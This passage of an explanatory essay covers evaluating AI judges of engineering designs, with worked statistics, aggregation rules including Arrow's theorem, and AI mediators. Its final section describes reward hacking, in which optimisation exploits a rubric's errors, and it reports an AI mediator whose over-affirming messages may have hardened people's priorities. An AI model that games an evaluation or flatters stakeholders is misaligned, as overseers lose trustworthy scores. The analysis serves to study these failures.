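This test can pass a bad judge because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose an expert gives half of the drone plans a 2 and the other half a 5, while a judge gives the first half a 5 and the second half a 2. The average difference is zero, so with enough plans the judge passes, even though it scores the plans the expert rated worse above the ones the expert rated better.

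In the study, one novice's creativity ratings had a rank correlation of −0.02 with Expert 1's, so they gave almost no information about which designs the expert preferred. The novice still passed the equivalence test because the average difference between their ratings was only 0.88 points.

The margin is also rather generous. Edwards and colleagues chose it because the experts' ratings of the same design typically differed by about a point. But the equivalence test uses the average difference, in which positive and negative differences cancel, and the two experts' creativity ratings differed by only 0.20 points on that measure. With a margin of half a point, the o3 judge would have failed against Expert 1 in the first run, because its average difference was 0.57.

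For reasons like this, Edwards and colleagues warn against relying on any single test. The margin should also depend on how the evaluator will use the score. A half-point difference may not matter when choosing 20 sketches for a second look, but it could decide whether a drone plan passes.

### What EngiBench's scores show about its judges

Zhou and colleagues used AI judges to score answers to EngiBench's 43 open-ended problems. Their rubrics covered up to four abilities: finding the relevant information, applying engineering knowledge, balancing objectives and handling uncertainty. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the two scores. People with engineering backgrounds then reviewed the results and adjusted them where necessary.

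Human experts averaged 8.74. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 16 models, all from early 2025 or before, with about 7.1 on the original problems and 7.0 on reworded versions. The human answers to the original problems were award-winning competition entries, and the answers to the reworded ones came from top students. Since judges had already chosen the competition entries as the best, 8.74 is probably well above what a typical engineer would score.

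Zhou and colleagues checked the AI judges' unadjusted scores against scores from human graders alone. Each model's average differed by at most 0.35 points between the two, and the models ranked in much the same order. This is good evidence that the judges can compare models over the whole set of problems.

Agreement between average AI and human scores is much weaker evidence about an AI judge's score for a single answer than about its average. If a judge gives 9 to a plan that deserves 5, and 5 to a plan that deserves 9, the average is correct but both scores are wrong. The operator has one drone plan to accept or reject, so it needs to know how often the judge is wrong about individual plans. To find out, researchers would have to compare the AI and human scores answer by answer.

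The judges' instructions also limit what they can check. The published prompt contains the answer and the rubric but no separate statement of the problem, so if the rubric omits a requirement, the judges have nowhere else to find it.

The published scoring notes suggest that this method works well for checking whether an answer covers a topic. For example, Llama 4 got zero for balancing objectives in one case because its answer had no analysis of trade-offs. It is harder to tell from text whether the work behind the answer is sound. An answer about assigning sheep to pens scored 9.475, with credit for a simulation of 1,000 random scenarios. The notes include the answer's description of the simulation but no record of anyone running it. As in the EngiAgent study, a high score for the text does not show that the solution is feasible.

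### When most designs are bad

Even a judge with respectable error rates can be wrong about most of the designs it accepts. Suppose that an AI system produces 100 drone plans, of which only six are sound. This is not an absurdly low number, since one of the systems in the EngiAgent study gave feasible answers to about 6% of its problems. Suppose also that the judge accepts 90% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones. On average, the results are:

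| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 5.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Unsound plans | 28.2 | 65.8 | 94 |
| All plans | 33.6 | 66.4 | 100 |

Only 16% of the accepted plans are sound (5.4 of 33.6). The judge is much better than chance at telling sound plans from unsound ones, but so many plans are unsound that the 30% of them it wrongly accepts outnumber the sound plans it accepts by about five to one.

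The judge's rejections are far more reliable, since about 99% of the plans it rejects are unsound. The operator could therefore use the judge to discard two thirds of the plans, but engineers should examine the rest before any are approved.

The judge's overall accuracy, 71%, would not have revealed the problem. A judge that rejected every plan would be right 94% of the time but never find a sound one. Evaluators need to know both error rates and how common sound plans are among those the judge will see. If they validate the judge on a set where half the plans are sound, 75% of the plans it accepts will be sound, and they may wrongly expect the same in use.

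Checking what can be calculated before using the judge would help a great deal. If a battery check removed 70 of the 94 unsound plans and none of the sound ones, and the judge still accepted 30% of the unsound plans it saw, it would wrongly accept about seven of the remaining 24. About 43% of the accepted plans would then be sound. The improvement would be smaller if plans that pass the battery check are harder to judge, which they may be.

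### Do different roles give independent judgments?

The operator could also require approval from two judges. If the second had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 4.9 sound plans and 8.5 unsound ones would pass both judges, so 36% of the accepted plans would be sound. If the second judge always made the same mistakes as the first, the figure would stay at 16%.

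Many recent systems use several agents based on one language model, each with a different professional role. *Harnessing Multi-Agent LLMs for Complex Engineering Problem-Solving* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) describes eight GPT-4o agents for assessing engineering students' design projects. One looks at how the student has formulated the problem, for example, and another at ethical and social effects. Mushtaq and colleagues tried the system on six project proposals and report that it gave richer and more inclusive results than a single agent. They appeal to the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that a large group can make better decisions than any one expert. But they describe this idea as applying to diverse and independent individuals, and eight prompts to one model may not provide that diversity or independence.

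*An Interactive Multi-Agent System for Evaluation of New Product Concepts* (Xuan, Ai and Lee, 2026) compared a similar panel with experts. The panel's eight agents, all based on GPT-4.1, had roles such as patent expert, engineer, market analyst and risk manager. They rated three ideas for professional computer monitors on six criteria. For each criterion, a coordinator started a discussion in which the relevant agents took turns. Each agent had to search the web or other sources for evidence, give a rating out of ten, and either challenge the previous ratings or explain why it agreed. The discussion ended when the agents reached consensus.

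At first, the panel barely distinguished between the monitors. It gave all three 9.0 for market opportunity and 7.0 for the resources they would need. Xuan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on professional reviews of 382 existing monitors. They compared the results with ratings from a display manufacturer's product development manager, who rated the technical criteria, and its marketing director, who rated the others. The table gives the total scores out of 60.

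| Monitor | Panel before fine-tuning | Panel after fine-tuning | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelMaster | 45.0 | 44.0 | 45.5 |
| PrecisionCAD | 45.5 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| DepthView 3D | 44.5 | 37.5 | 40.0 |

(The paper gives DepthView 3D's total after fine-tuning as 38.5, but the six ratings add up to 37.5. The ranking is the same either way.)

After fine-tuning, the panel ranked the monitors in the same order as the experts, and all 18 of its ratings were within half a point of theirs. The close ratings are better evidence than the matching order, which Xuan and colleagues consider their most significant finding, because a random ranking of three products would match one time in six. However, the ratings also cover only those three products, and only one expert rated each criterion, so we don't know how much a second expert would have differed. The original panel had all eight roles but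 put PrecisionCAD first, so assigning roles was not enough to produce the experts' ranking.

The discussion did change some ratings for good reasons. In one case, the market analyst gave a high rating because the display industry was growing. The risk manager then found that the growth was mostly in consumer entertainment, and the analyst lowered the rating. An agent assigned to look for risks may search for evidence that another agent would miss. In the drone case, an agent responsible for noise would be more likely to check for flights at five in the morning.

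This is a useful division of labour, but it does not make the agents' errors independent. If GPT-4.1 has a mistaken belief about the market, every agent may share it. The agents also see each other's ratings and have to reach consensus, so their final agreement adds little to the evidence they discussed. A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If n judges make equally large errors and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, their average rating is about as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

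n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Eight judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges. If their errors are identical, any number of roles is equivalent to one judge.

To estimate how correlated the agents' errors are, an evaluator can have every agent rate the same designs before any discussion and compare their errors. Running the same model eight times without roles would also help. If those runs do just as well, the benefit comes from repetition rather than from the roles. Models from different companies might make less similar errors, but they may have learned from much of the same text, so their independence needs testing too.

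### When experts have good reasons to disagree

Disagreement between experts is sometimes the most important information an evaluation produces, not just a problem for measurement. Suppose five experts rate a drone plan from 1 to 6. Four give it a 5, and the fifth gives it a 1 because the route runs between two tall buildings that would reflect the noise into people's bedrooms. The average is 4.2. An AI judge that gives the plan a 4 would look better in the usual statistics than the fifth expert because its rating is closer to the average, even though that expert may be the only one who noticed the problem.

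Edwards and colleagues compared their AI judges with each expert separately, which shows this kind of disagreement. In a second case study, three experts rated 143 sketches of smartphone holders. Expert 1's uniqueness ratings differed consistently from those of the other two experts. Four of the five AI judges matched Expert 1 less well than Expert 2. The o3 judge, for example, passed an average of 8.3 tests against Expert 2 and 3.3 against Expert 1.

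Edwards and colleagues suggest that AI judges may be worse at learning the preferences of an expert who diverges from the others. The choice of examples could have contributed to this, because all nine examples in each prompt were designs on which the experts agreed. They gave the model no information about what Expert 1 saw differently. Such examples are sensible for teaching a shared standard, but they leave out the cases in which one expert might have noticed something the others missed.

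The ratings do not show whether Expert 1 was right. An expert may give low ratings because they use the scale more strictly, have different priorities, or know a fact that the others do not. Averaging is safe only for differences in how experts use the scale. If the expert who gave the drone plan a 1 is right about the noise, the other four should reconsider. But expertise cannot settle a disagreement about how to weigh quiet against cheap deliveries.

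Doshi-Velez and Glassman, in *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, argue that what counts as a correct output often depends on the user's own goals and values. For example, a cyclist, a parent and a long-distance commuter may value different ideas for public works. They conclude that testing an AI system in advance can reveal problems, but that good results do not justify confidence in the system once people use it for their own purposes. People should therefore have tools that help them check the output when they use it.

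They are particularly concerned about omissions from an output, because users can ignore an irrelevant point but may never learn of a missing one. For example, automatic meeting minutes can omit an important minority view, which is then lost to everyone who reads only the minutes. One remedy they consider is a second summary of what the first omitted, but they warn it could also be wrong.

An average score can hide a minority view in the same way. If the operator receives only the 4.2, it has no reason to measure the noise between the two buildings. With all five ratings and the reasons for them, it can send someone there with a microphone during a trial flight.

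## Combining the verdicts of stakeholders who disagree

Even if everyone accepts the same facts about the drone plans, the residents and the operator can still disagree because they weigh quiet and cost differently. To reach one decision, they need an aggregation rule, which combines several criteria or several stakeholders' verdicts into a single result.

### Three plans with undisputed scores

In the invented drone case, the operator has narrowed its options to three feasible plans. Plan A flies the shortest routes at all hours. Plan B uses quiet aircraft that can't fly in strong wind. Plan C uses heavier aircraft that fly in most weather, with spares on standby. Experts have scored each plan out of 10 for cost (a high score means cheap), quiet and reliability, and nobody disputes the scores. The groups weight the criteria differently:

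| | Cost | Quiet | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Residents | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clinic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Each group multiplies a plan's scores by its own weights and adds the results to get a weighted sum. For example, the operator's total for Plan A is 0.6 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.5.

| Plan | Cost | Quiet | Reliability | Operator's total | Residents' total | Clinic's total |
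|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The operator prefers plan A, the residents prefer B, and the clinic prefers C. An AI system could fill in this table correctly and still be unable to determine which plan to recommend.

### What different rules select

The least controversial rule is Pareto dominance. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. A fourth plan that scored 6, 7 and 3 would be worse than B on every criterion, so all three groups would prefer B, and an evaluator could discard the fourth plan without knowing anyone's weights. But the evaluator couldn't use dominance to choose between A, B and C, because each is some group's favourite.

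Other rules do choose, but they choose differently:

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three criteria | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | B wins |
| Average of the three groups' totals | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.3 | C wins |
| Lowest total for any group | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.4 | C wins |

The first rule treats the criteria equally, and the second treats the groups equally. Averaging the groups' totals is equivalent to a weighted sum that gives cost a weight of about 0.27, quiet about 0.30 and reliability about 0.43. Reliability gets the most weight because the operator and the residents also care about it somewhat.

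The groups could vote instead. The operator and the clinic prefer A to B, the operator and the residents prefer B to C, and the residents and the clinic prefer C to A. Each plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and majority voting produces no overall winner. If the groups vote on two plans first and then put the winner against the third, the third plan always wins, so the order of the votes decides the outcome.

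A minimum threshold is closest to the ordinary idea of a solved problem. If every group's total must be at least 6, no plan solves the problem. If the threshold is 5, only C does, and at 4.5 both B and C do. Two AI judges could agree on every score and weight and still disagree about whether the problem is solved, because they used different thresholds.

### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to hope that a cleverer rule would avoid these difficulties. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits this hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) introduces the proof with the same three rankings as in the drone case, which the Marquis de Condorcet had studied in 1785. Arrow considered rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and produce one overall ranking. He set five conditions:

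- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- **Social ordering.** The result is a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers B to C, the result ranks B above C.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the result ranks A against B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on what they think of C.

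Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule that has to work for every set of rankings can meet all five conditions. Some sets of rankings still produce a clear winner without a cycle. If all three groups ranked C first, for example, a majority vote would choose C.

Majority voting violates social ordering because it can produce a cycle. Letting the operator decide violates non-dictatorship. The Borda count, which gives points for position in each ranking, violates independence. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, all three drone plans get 6 points. If the operator moved B from second place to last, B would drop to 5 points and rank below A, even though no stakeholder's preference between A and B would have changed.

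The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. The encyclopedia gives an example with four options, where a voter's first choice gets four points and the last gets one. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter dishonestly puts B last, B gets only 9 points and A wins. Borda is said to have replied that his method was meant for honest people.

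Another option is to give up unrestricted domain, if people's preferences have a suitable pattern. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle. If the clinic's second choice were B instead of A, the drone plans could be arranged in the order A, B, C, and B would beat both of the others. The encyclopedia cites evidence from organised public discussions that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern, so discussion can make a majority decision possible even when people keep their different favourites.

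### Does the theorem apply to engineering design?

The engineer George Hazelrigg argued in 1996 that Arrow's theorem mattered greatly to engineering design. He criticised two popular approaches, Total Quality Management and Quality Function Deployment, which try to build what customers want into a product. *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) reports that he called both approaches "logically inconsistent" and claimed that the satisfaction of customers as a group does not exist.

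Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem has "only indirect application" to engineering. In their view, a design decision may involve many people but depends on combining criteria, not on counting votes. They also argued that for engineering criteria, usually either less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. This would make preferences single-peaked and avoid the problem.

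*Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) gives a counterexample with four designs of increasing power, a, b, c and d. From lightest to heaviest, the order is a, b, c, d. Ranked by power relative to weight, it is c, b, d, a, and ranked by cost, it is d, a, b, c. Each criterion follows a simple pattern, but no single ordering of the designs along a line makes all three rankings single-peaked. If two designs are compared by which is better on more criteria, a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a.

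The drone plans have the same problem. They rank A, B, C on cost, B, C, A on quiet, and C, A, B on reliability. An engineer choosing alone would still face a cycle if, of any two plans, they always preferred the one that was better on more criteria.

Maarten Franssen, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2005 that combining criteria has the same structure as combining people's preferences, so the theorem applies to both. He acknowledged one difference, which is that voters usually count equally and criteria usually do not. Gaertner replies that unequal weights are easy to accommodate, for example by counting an important criterion more than once.

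Jacobs and colleagues think the participants were partly arguing about different questions. Hazelrigg wrote about combining customers' preferences, whereas Scott and Antonsson wrote about combining a design's performance on several criteria. Jacobs and colleagues restate the theorem for the second problem and illustrate it with three design concepts, scored for yield, safety, controllability and revenue. On a five-point scale, concept A wins with 14 points, ahead of B with 13 and C with 11. If the team instead gives three points to the best concept on each criterion, two to the next and one to the worst, B wins with 9 points, ahead of A with 8 and C with 7. B's safety was "inadequate" on the five-point scale, but the ranks show only that it was the worst of the three.

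Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, show that the pairwise comparison chart, a common engineering tool, gives the same results as the Borda count. The chart therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. They accept that this is devastating in theory but doubt that it is as serious in practice.

Franssen and Gaertner seem right that a method that uses only rankings faces the same problem whether it combines people or criteria. But engineers often have more than rankings. For example, they know how many decibels quieter one aircraft is than another, and they can include this in a score. This helps only if they can compare a gain on one criterion with a loss on another, or a gain for one group with a loss for another.

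### Comparing one group's gain with another's loss

The operator's totals put A ahead of B by 1.3 points and B ahead of C by 0.8, and a ranking would leave out these margins. However, according to the encyclopedia, the economist Amartya Sen showed that knowing the strength of each person's preferences can help escape the impossibility result only if those strengths can be compared between people.

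In the drone case, for example, suppose the operator doubles all its totals. It still prefers the same plans by the same proportions, so the new totals describe its preferences just as well. But when the three groups' totals are added, A now gets 25.2, C 24.4 and B 24.2, so A wins instead of C. If the residents triple their totals instead, B wins with 32.2, ahead of C with 31.4. Each plan can therefore win with no change in what any group wants. To choose a plan, somebody has to decide how much a point for the operator is worth compared with a point for the residents, and whether the residents should count for more because there are more of them.

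If the totals were comparable, the stakeholders could meaningfully add them up or choose the plan that is best for the worst-off group, an idea based on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle. With the original totals, both rules select C. In other cases they can select different plans, so the stakeholders would still have to choose between the rules.

Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, or satisfaction, to another's. His view has some force, because no instrument measures satisfaction on the same scale for everyone. But people make rough comparisons all the time. Most would agree that waking a whole street is worse than adding a cent to the operator's costs. Such comparisons can settle extreme cases, but they help less when the totals are as close as they are here.

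Jacobs and colleagues raise further problems in engineering. Mandatory constraints, such as a minimum strength for a part, limit which trade-offs are possible. People also treat some moral values as "protected", meaning they refuse to trade them for anything. Converting every measurement to a common scale doesn't solve these problems, because somebody still has to choose the conversion.

They also use this point to explain another part of the engineering dispute. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney claimed that Hazelrigg and Franssen had misinterpreted Arrow's theorem, and proposed calculating a group's utility from its members' utilities. Jacobs and colleagues see no misinterpretation. Keeney assumed that the members' utilities could be compared with one another, while Hazelrigg and Franssen kept Arrow's assumption that they could not.

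Grades do not reliably avoid the need to compare people's satisfaction. If everyone grades each option as good, acceptable or poor, an evaluator can rank the options by their middle grade, and this rule satisfies versions of all five of Arrow's conditions. If the groups' totals serve as grades, the middle grade is 6.0 for A and 6.2 for both B and C. But according to the encyclopedia, a similar impossibility returns if people may have very different standards for the same grade. The threshold of 6 for every group has the same weakness, since the clinic may grade more harshly than the residents.

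### Letting an AI system infer the priorities

If no rule is neutral, an AI system that recommends a drone plan has to get its priorities from somewhere, and one proposal is that it should work them out from the situation. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that many failures of advanced AI systems come from pursuing the wrong objective for the situation, even when the systems are capable of pursuing the right one. For example, summarising a document may be harmless if the user owns it, but may violate privacy if it contains another person's data.

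They describe a choice rule with three main steps:

1. Identify which objectives matter in this context, which of them are mandatory, whose interests count and what is uncertain.
2. Discard every action that violates a mandatory constraint.
3. Choose the best remaining action according to the other preferences.

The possible actions include asking a question, refusing, admitting uncertainty and referring the decision to a person. One of these may be the right choice if no action passes the second step or the system can't tell which constraints apply.

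Zhou, Chen and He prove that a fixed weighted sum can't always combine stakeholders' verdicts correctly. Suppose two cities are choosing between plans A and C. Each plan gets the same scores in both cities, but the second city has a law against the night flights in Plan A. A weighted sum that uses only the scores will choose the same plan in both cities. If A is the right choice in the first city, the sum must be wrong in one of them, whatever its weights. The researchers accept that a weighted sum could work if it also included the law as an input, so the proof applies only to sums that leave out such context.

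A serious problem is that deciding which objectives are mandatory can decide the whole dispute. Suppose the system makes one criterion mandatory, with a minimum score of 5, and the groups then vote on the two plans that remain:

| Mandatory criterion | Plan ruled out | Winner of the vote | Whose favourite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | C | A | Operator |
| Quiet | A | B | Residents |
| Reliability | B | C | Clinic |

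The group whose main concern is treated as mandatory gets its favourite plan. Zhou, Chen and He acknowledge that they have not resolved who has the authority to define objectives or how affected people can contest them. Their choice rule does allow a system to refer a dispute about authority to people, but the system would first have to notice the dispute. The agents in AM-Bench, described earlier, usually carried on working without asking a question when a constraint was missing. Zhou, Chen and He suggest testing systems on pairs of similar requests that call for different priorities, but their paper proposes a framework and reports no such test.

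### Using an explicit voting rule

Another approach is to have an AI system apply a rule that people can inspect. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss the Habermas Machine, a system developed at Google DeepMind to help people with different views find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and it works by simulating an election:

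1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the participants see the winning statement or the top few.
5. The participants vote on the statements they see and write criticisms of the winner. The system then repeats the process with the criticisms included.

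A developer can change the voting rule without retraining the models. Tessler and colleagues point out that this allows different ideas of fairness, such as giving more weight to minorities. An earlier version of the system averaged the participants' predicted satisfaction in one setting and considered only the least satisfied participant in another. The current version uses rankings, partly because people can benefit from exaggerating how strongly they feel. In the drone case, for example, if the operator claimed to care only about cost, the average of the three totals would be 6.4 for A, 6.3 for B and 5.9 for C, so A would win instead of C.

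Critics can fairly object that an explicit rule only moves the disagreement to the choice of rule, since the operator, residents and clinic would each have a reason to support a rule that selects their favourite. The Habermas Machine's usual rule, the Schulze method, doesn't help in the drone case. It resolves cycles by comparing the strength of the majorities, but every majority here is two to one, so all three options tie.

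The best reply is that people can agree on a rule before they know which option it favours, and that everyone can check whether the system followed it. Neither is possible if a language model just announces a compromise. The participants also vote on the statements, so they can catch some errors in the predicted rankings. Replacing their votes with predicted ones would remove this protection and bring back the problems with simulated stakeholders.

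Some methods don't choose a single winner. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two of them. Pol.is groups people by how they vote on short statements and shows where they agree and disagree. A method by Fish and colleagues selects several statements to represent opinions in proportion to their support. Both help describe a disagreement, but the city still has to decide which drones may fly.

### Leaving the choice to a political process

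*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone cannot settle such questions. It distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where no standard or consensus exists yet. An AI system could find out how many night flights the residents would accept by asking them, but only if they have already discussed it and agreed on a number.

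Dobbe and colleagues also use the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which the options are on a par. Two options are on a par when they matter about equally but are so different in kind that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Quiet nights and reliable medicines may be an example. Chang had a single person's choice in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and amounts of power, which makes the choice political.

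They want developers to identify hard choices during design and give the people affected a way to influence those choices, rather than choose on their behalf. Like Pesch and Vermaas, they value dissent, because an unexpected objection can show that the specification is wrong.

Political processes also have problems, however. Tessler and colleagues describe a public consultation that produced a new system for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the system, but it took 20 years to produce. Public consultations can also give too much influence to groups with more time, money or knowledge. If the city spent years debating drones, the clinic's patients would have to wait. The operator could probably also afford more consultants than the residents could. A council vote is an aggregation rule too, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

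Supporters of a political process can point to the difference noted earlier, that residents can object to a council's decision and later vote the councillors out. They don't have to claim that the process avoids the theorem or finds the best plan. This argument seems right, but it concerns who should make the final decision. Before then, an AI system could still calculate what each rule would select, remove dominated plans and show the council which weights would change the result. It should present these results separately, because a single recommendation would conceal the choice of rule.

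### Experiments with AI mediators

AI systems can also help stakeholders reach an agreement themselves. In a 2024 experiment that Tessler and colleagues summarise, small groups in the UK used the Habermas Machine to discuss divisive political questions, spending about 15 minutes on each. Participants endorsed its statements more than those written by human mediators. It produced them in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. The groups were also less divided after the discussion. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement.

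The system's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them. After processing the criticisms, the system tended to give minority views more than proportional weight. Some people might welcome this shift, but nobody chose it, and the explicit voting rule did not prevent it.

Endorsing a statement is also easier than accepting a decision. The residents, the operator and the clinic might all endorse a statement that the city needs reliable deliveries and quiet nights, without being any closer to choosing a plan.

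*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediation in disputes that ended in a deal or a walkout. The study recruited 164 people to play a seller and 50 to act as mediators. GPT-4o always played the buyer, who believed that the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued about a refund, the negative reviews they had posted about each other, and apologies. Each dispute had a human mediator, an AI mediator or no mediator. After each message in the AI-mediated disputes, a small GPT-5 model rated from 1 to 10 whether to intervene, and a larger one wrote the intervention if the rating was above 7.

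The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and they suggested significantly more trade-offs. The evidence that they helped the two sides reach better deals is weaker, because their advantage in disputes with more room for a mutually beneficial deal was only "marginally significant". The human mediators were novices, so the experiment does not show how AI systems compare with professionals.

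The experiment also had to assume that satisfaction is comparable between the two sides. Each side divided 100 points among the issues, and Hale and Gratch measured the joint gain by adding the two sides' points. The buyer gave 57 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping its negative review, while the average seller gave 38.9 to avoiding the refund and 30.3 to having the review removed. If the seller pays a full refund and the buyer removes the review, the total for these two issues is 87.3 points. If they settle with no refund and the review left up, it is 52.9. The exchange therefore has a much higher joint gain, but the average seller would get 8.6 points less from it. The points were also not very stable. When participants stated their preferences again afterwards, the average correlation with their earlier ones was only 0.58.

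A mediator can also influence how much people care about an issue. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested an AI system that talks to people to prepare them for a negotiation. In its first study, participants' ratings of how well they had been prepared were broadly similar for the AI system and human mediators. But 36.6% of the AI system's messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages, and users often called the system "too positive". On average, participants' ratings of how important the issues were rose by 0.20 with the AI system and fell by 0.36 with human mediators. The study suggests that the affirmation may have made people less flexible, although these figures don't prove it. The researchers then changed the prompts so that the system would challenge people more.

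In the drone case, a mediator that kept assuring the operator that its concern about cost was reasonable could lead the operator to give cost more weight. As the example of exaggeration showed, a large enough increase would change the winning plan from C to A.

A mediator may help most by suggesting a plan that nobody has considered. Suppose it proposes Plan D, which uses Plan B's quiet aircraft but sends a van to the clinic when the wind is too strong for them. The van adds some cost and noise, so the experts score the plan 6 for cost, 7 for quiet and 7 for reliability. The totals are 6.4 for the operator, 6.9 for the residents and 6.9 for the clinic. No group ranks Plan D first, but it meets the threshold of 6 for every group, has the highest average by either method and beats each of the other plans by two votes to one. Not every dispute has such a plan, and engineers would have to check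 that the van could reach the clinic in time. But an AI system can easily suggest many alternatives, and the stakeholders don't have to agree on a rule before it starts looking.

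## What happens when a system is optimised to pass the evaluation

An AI system that can suggest many plans can also search them for the one with the best score. Suppose the operator, the residents and the clinic have agreed on a rubric and a rule for combining their verdicts, and the operator tells the system to keep revising its drone plan until the score stops rising. Even if the rubric gave reasonably accurate scores to earlier plans, its score for this one may be inaccurate, because the system keeps any revision that raises the score, including revisions that only exploit the rubric's mistakes.

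This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. In AI it is usually called reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the intended objective, or that harm it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because selecting the highest score is enough to cause part of the problem.

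### Picking the best of 100 plans

Suppose that every plan has a true quality V, and that the judge's score U is this quality plus an error E:

U = V + E

Suppose also that V and E both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, and that the errors are unrelated to quality. The expected quality of a plan with score U is then:

expected V = U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

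Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If V and E both have a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is one half, so a plan that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.

The highest of 100 such scores averages 3.55, so the plan that gets it has an expected quality of 1.77. A perfect judge would pick a plan with an expected quality of 2.51. If the judge is less accurate and its errors have a standard deviation of 2, expected quality falls from half of the score to one fifth. The top score then rises to an average of 5.61, but the expected quality of the plan that gets it falls to 1.12.

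If the operator picked a plan at random, the judge's errors would average zero. By picking the top score, it tends to pick a plan that the judge has overrated. This is why a judge can be adequate for occasional grading and still mislead when its score becomes the target. The overestimate grows with the number of plans, as the table shows for errors with a standard deviation of 2:

| Plans compared | Average top score | Expected quality of that plan | Average overestimate |
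|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

Quality still improves as the search gets longer. Under these assumptions the operator should choose the top plan, but it shouldn't believe the score.

### When a longer search gives a worse plan

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one, where they can cancel the gain from searching.

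Suppose the judge scores plans perfectly, except that one plan in 100, regardless of quality, triggers a software fault that adds a bonus to its score. The bonuses vary widely and are far larger than any difference in quality. If any plan triggers the fault, the one with the largest bonus wins, and its expected quality is zero, the same as an average plan's. Otherwise, the best plan wins.

| Plans compared | Chance that no plan triggers the fault | Expected quality of the winner |
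|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.39 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.00 |

An evaluator who checked the judge on ten plans would probably miss the fault, but a search through 1,000 plans would almost certainly find it.

### When the score leaves something out

If a rubric omits an objective that conflicts with the ones it rewards, optimising for the rubric selects against that objective. Random error in measuring the objective would instead make the search less effective at finding plans that meet it. Suppose the rubric rewards only low cost, and cheaper plans tend to be louder, with a correlation of −0.5 between cheapness and quiet. The cheapest of 100 plans is then, on average, 2.51 standard deviations cheaper than a typical plan and 1.25 standard deviations louder.

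Averaging scores from several judges reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct for an objective missing from their shared rubric. A system that designs new plans can exploit that omission further than one that chooses from a list, because it can keep inventing cheaper and louder plans.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a broader version of this argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He worried that AI would become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, and that this would widen the gap between those goals and the ones people cannot measure. One of his examples is reducing reported crime instead of preventing crime.

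Christiano's essay forecast this problem but did not test it. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it on a small scale in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. They optimised language models against a learned reward model and checked the results with a "gold" reward model that stood in for the true objective. The gold score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

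### Training a model against a rubric

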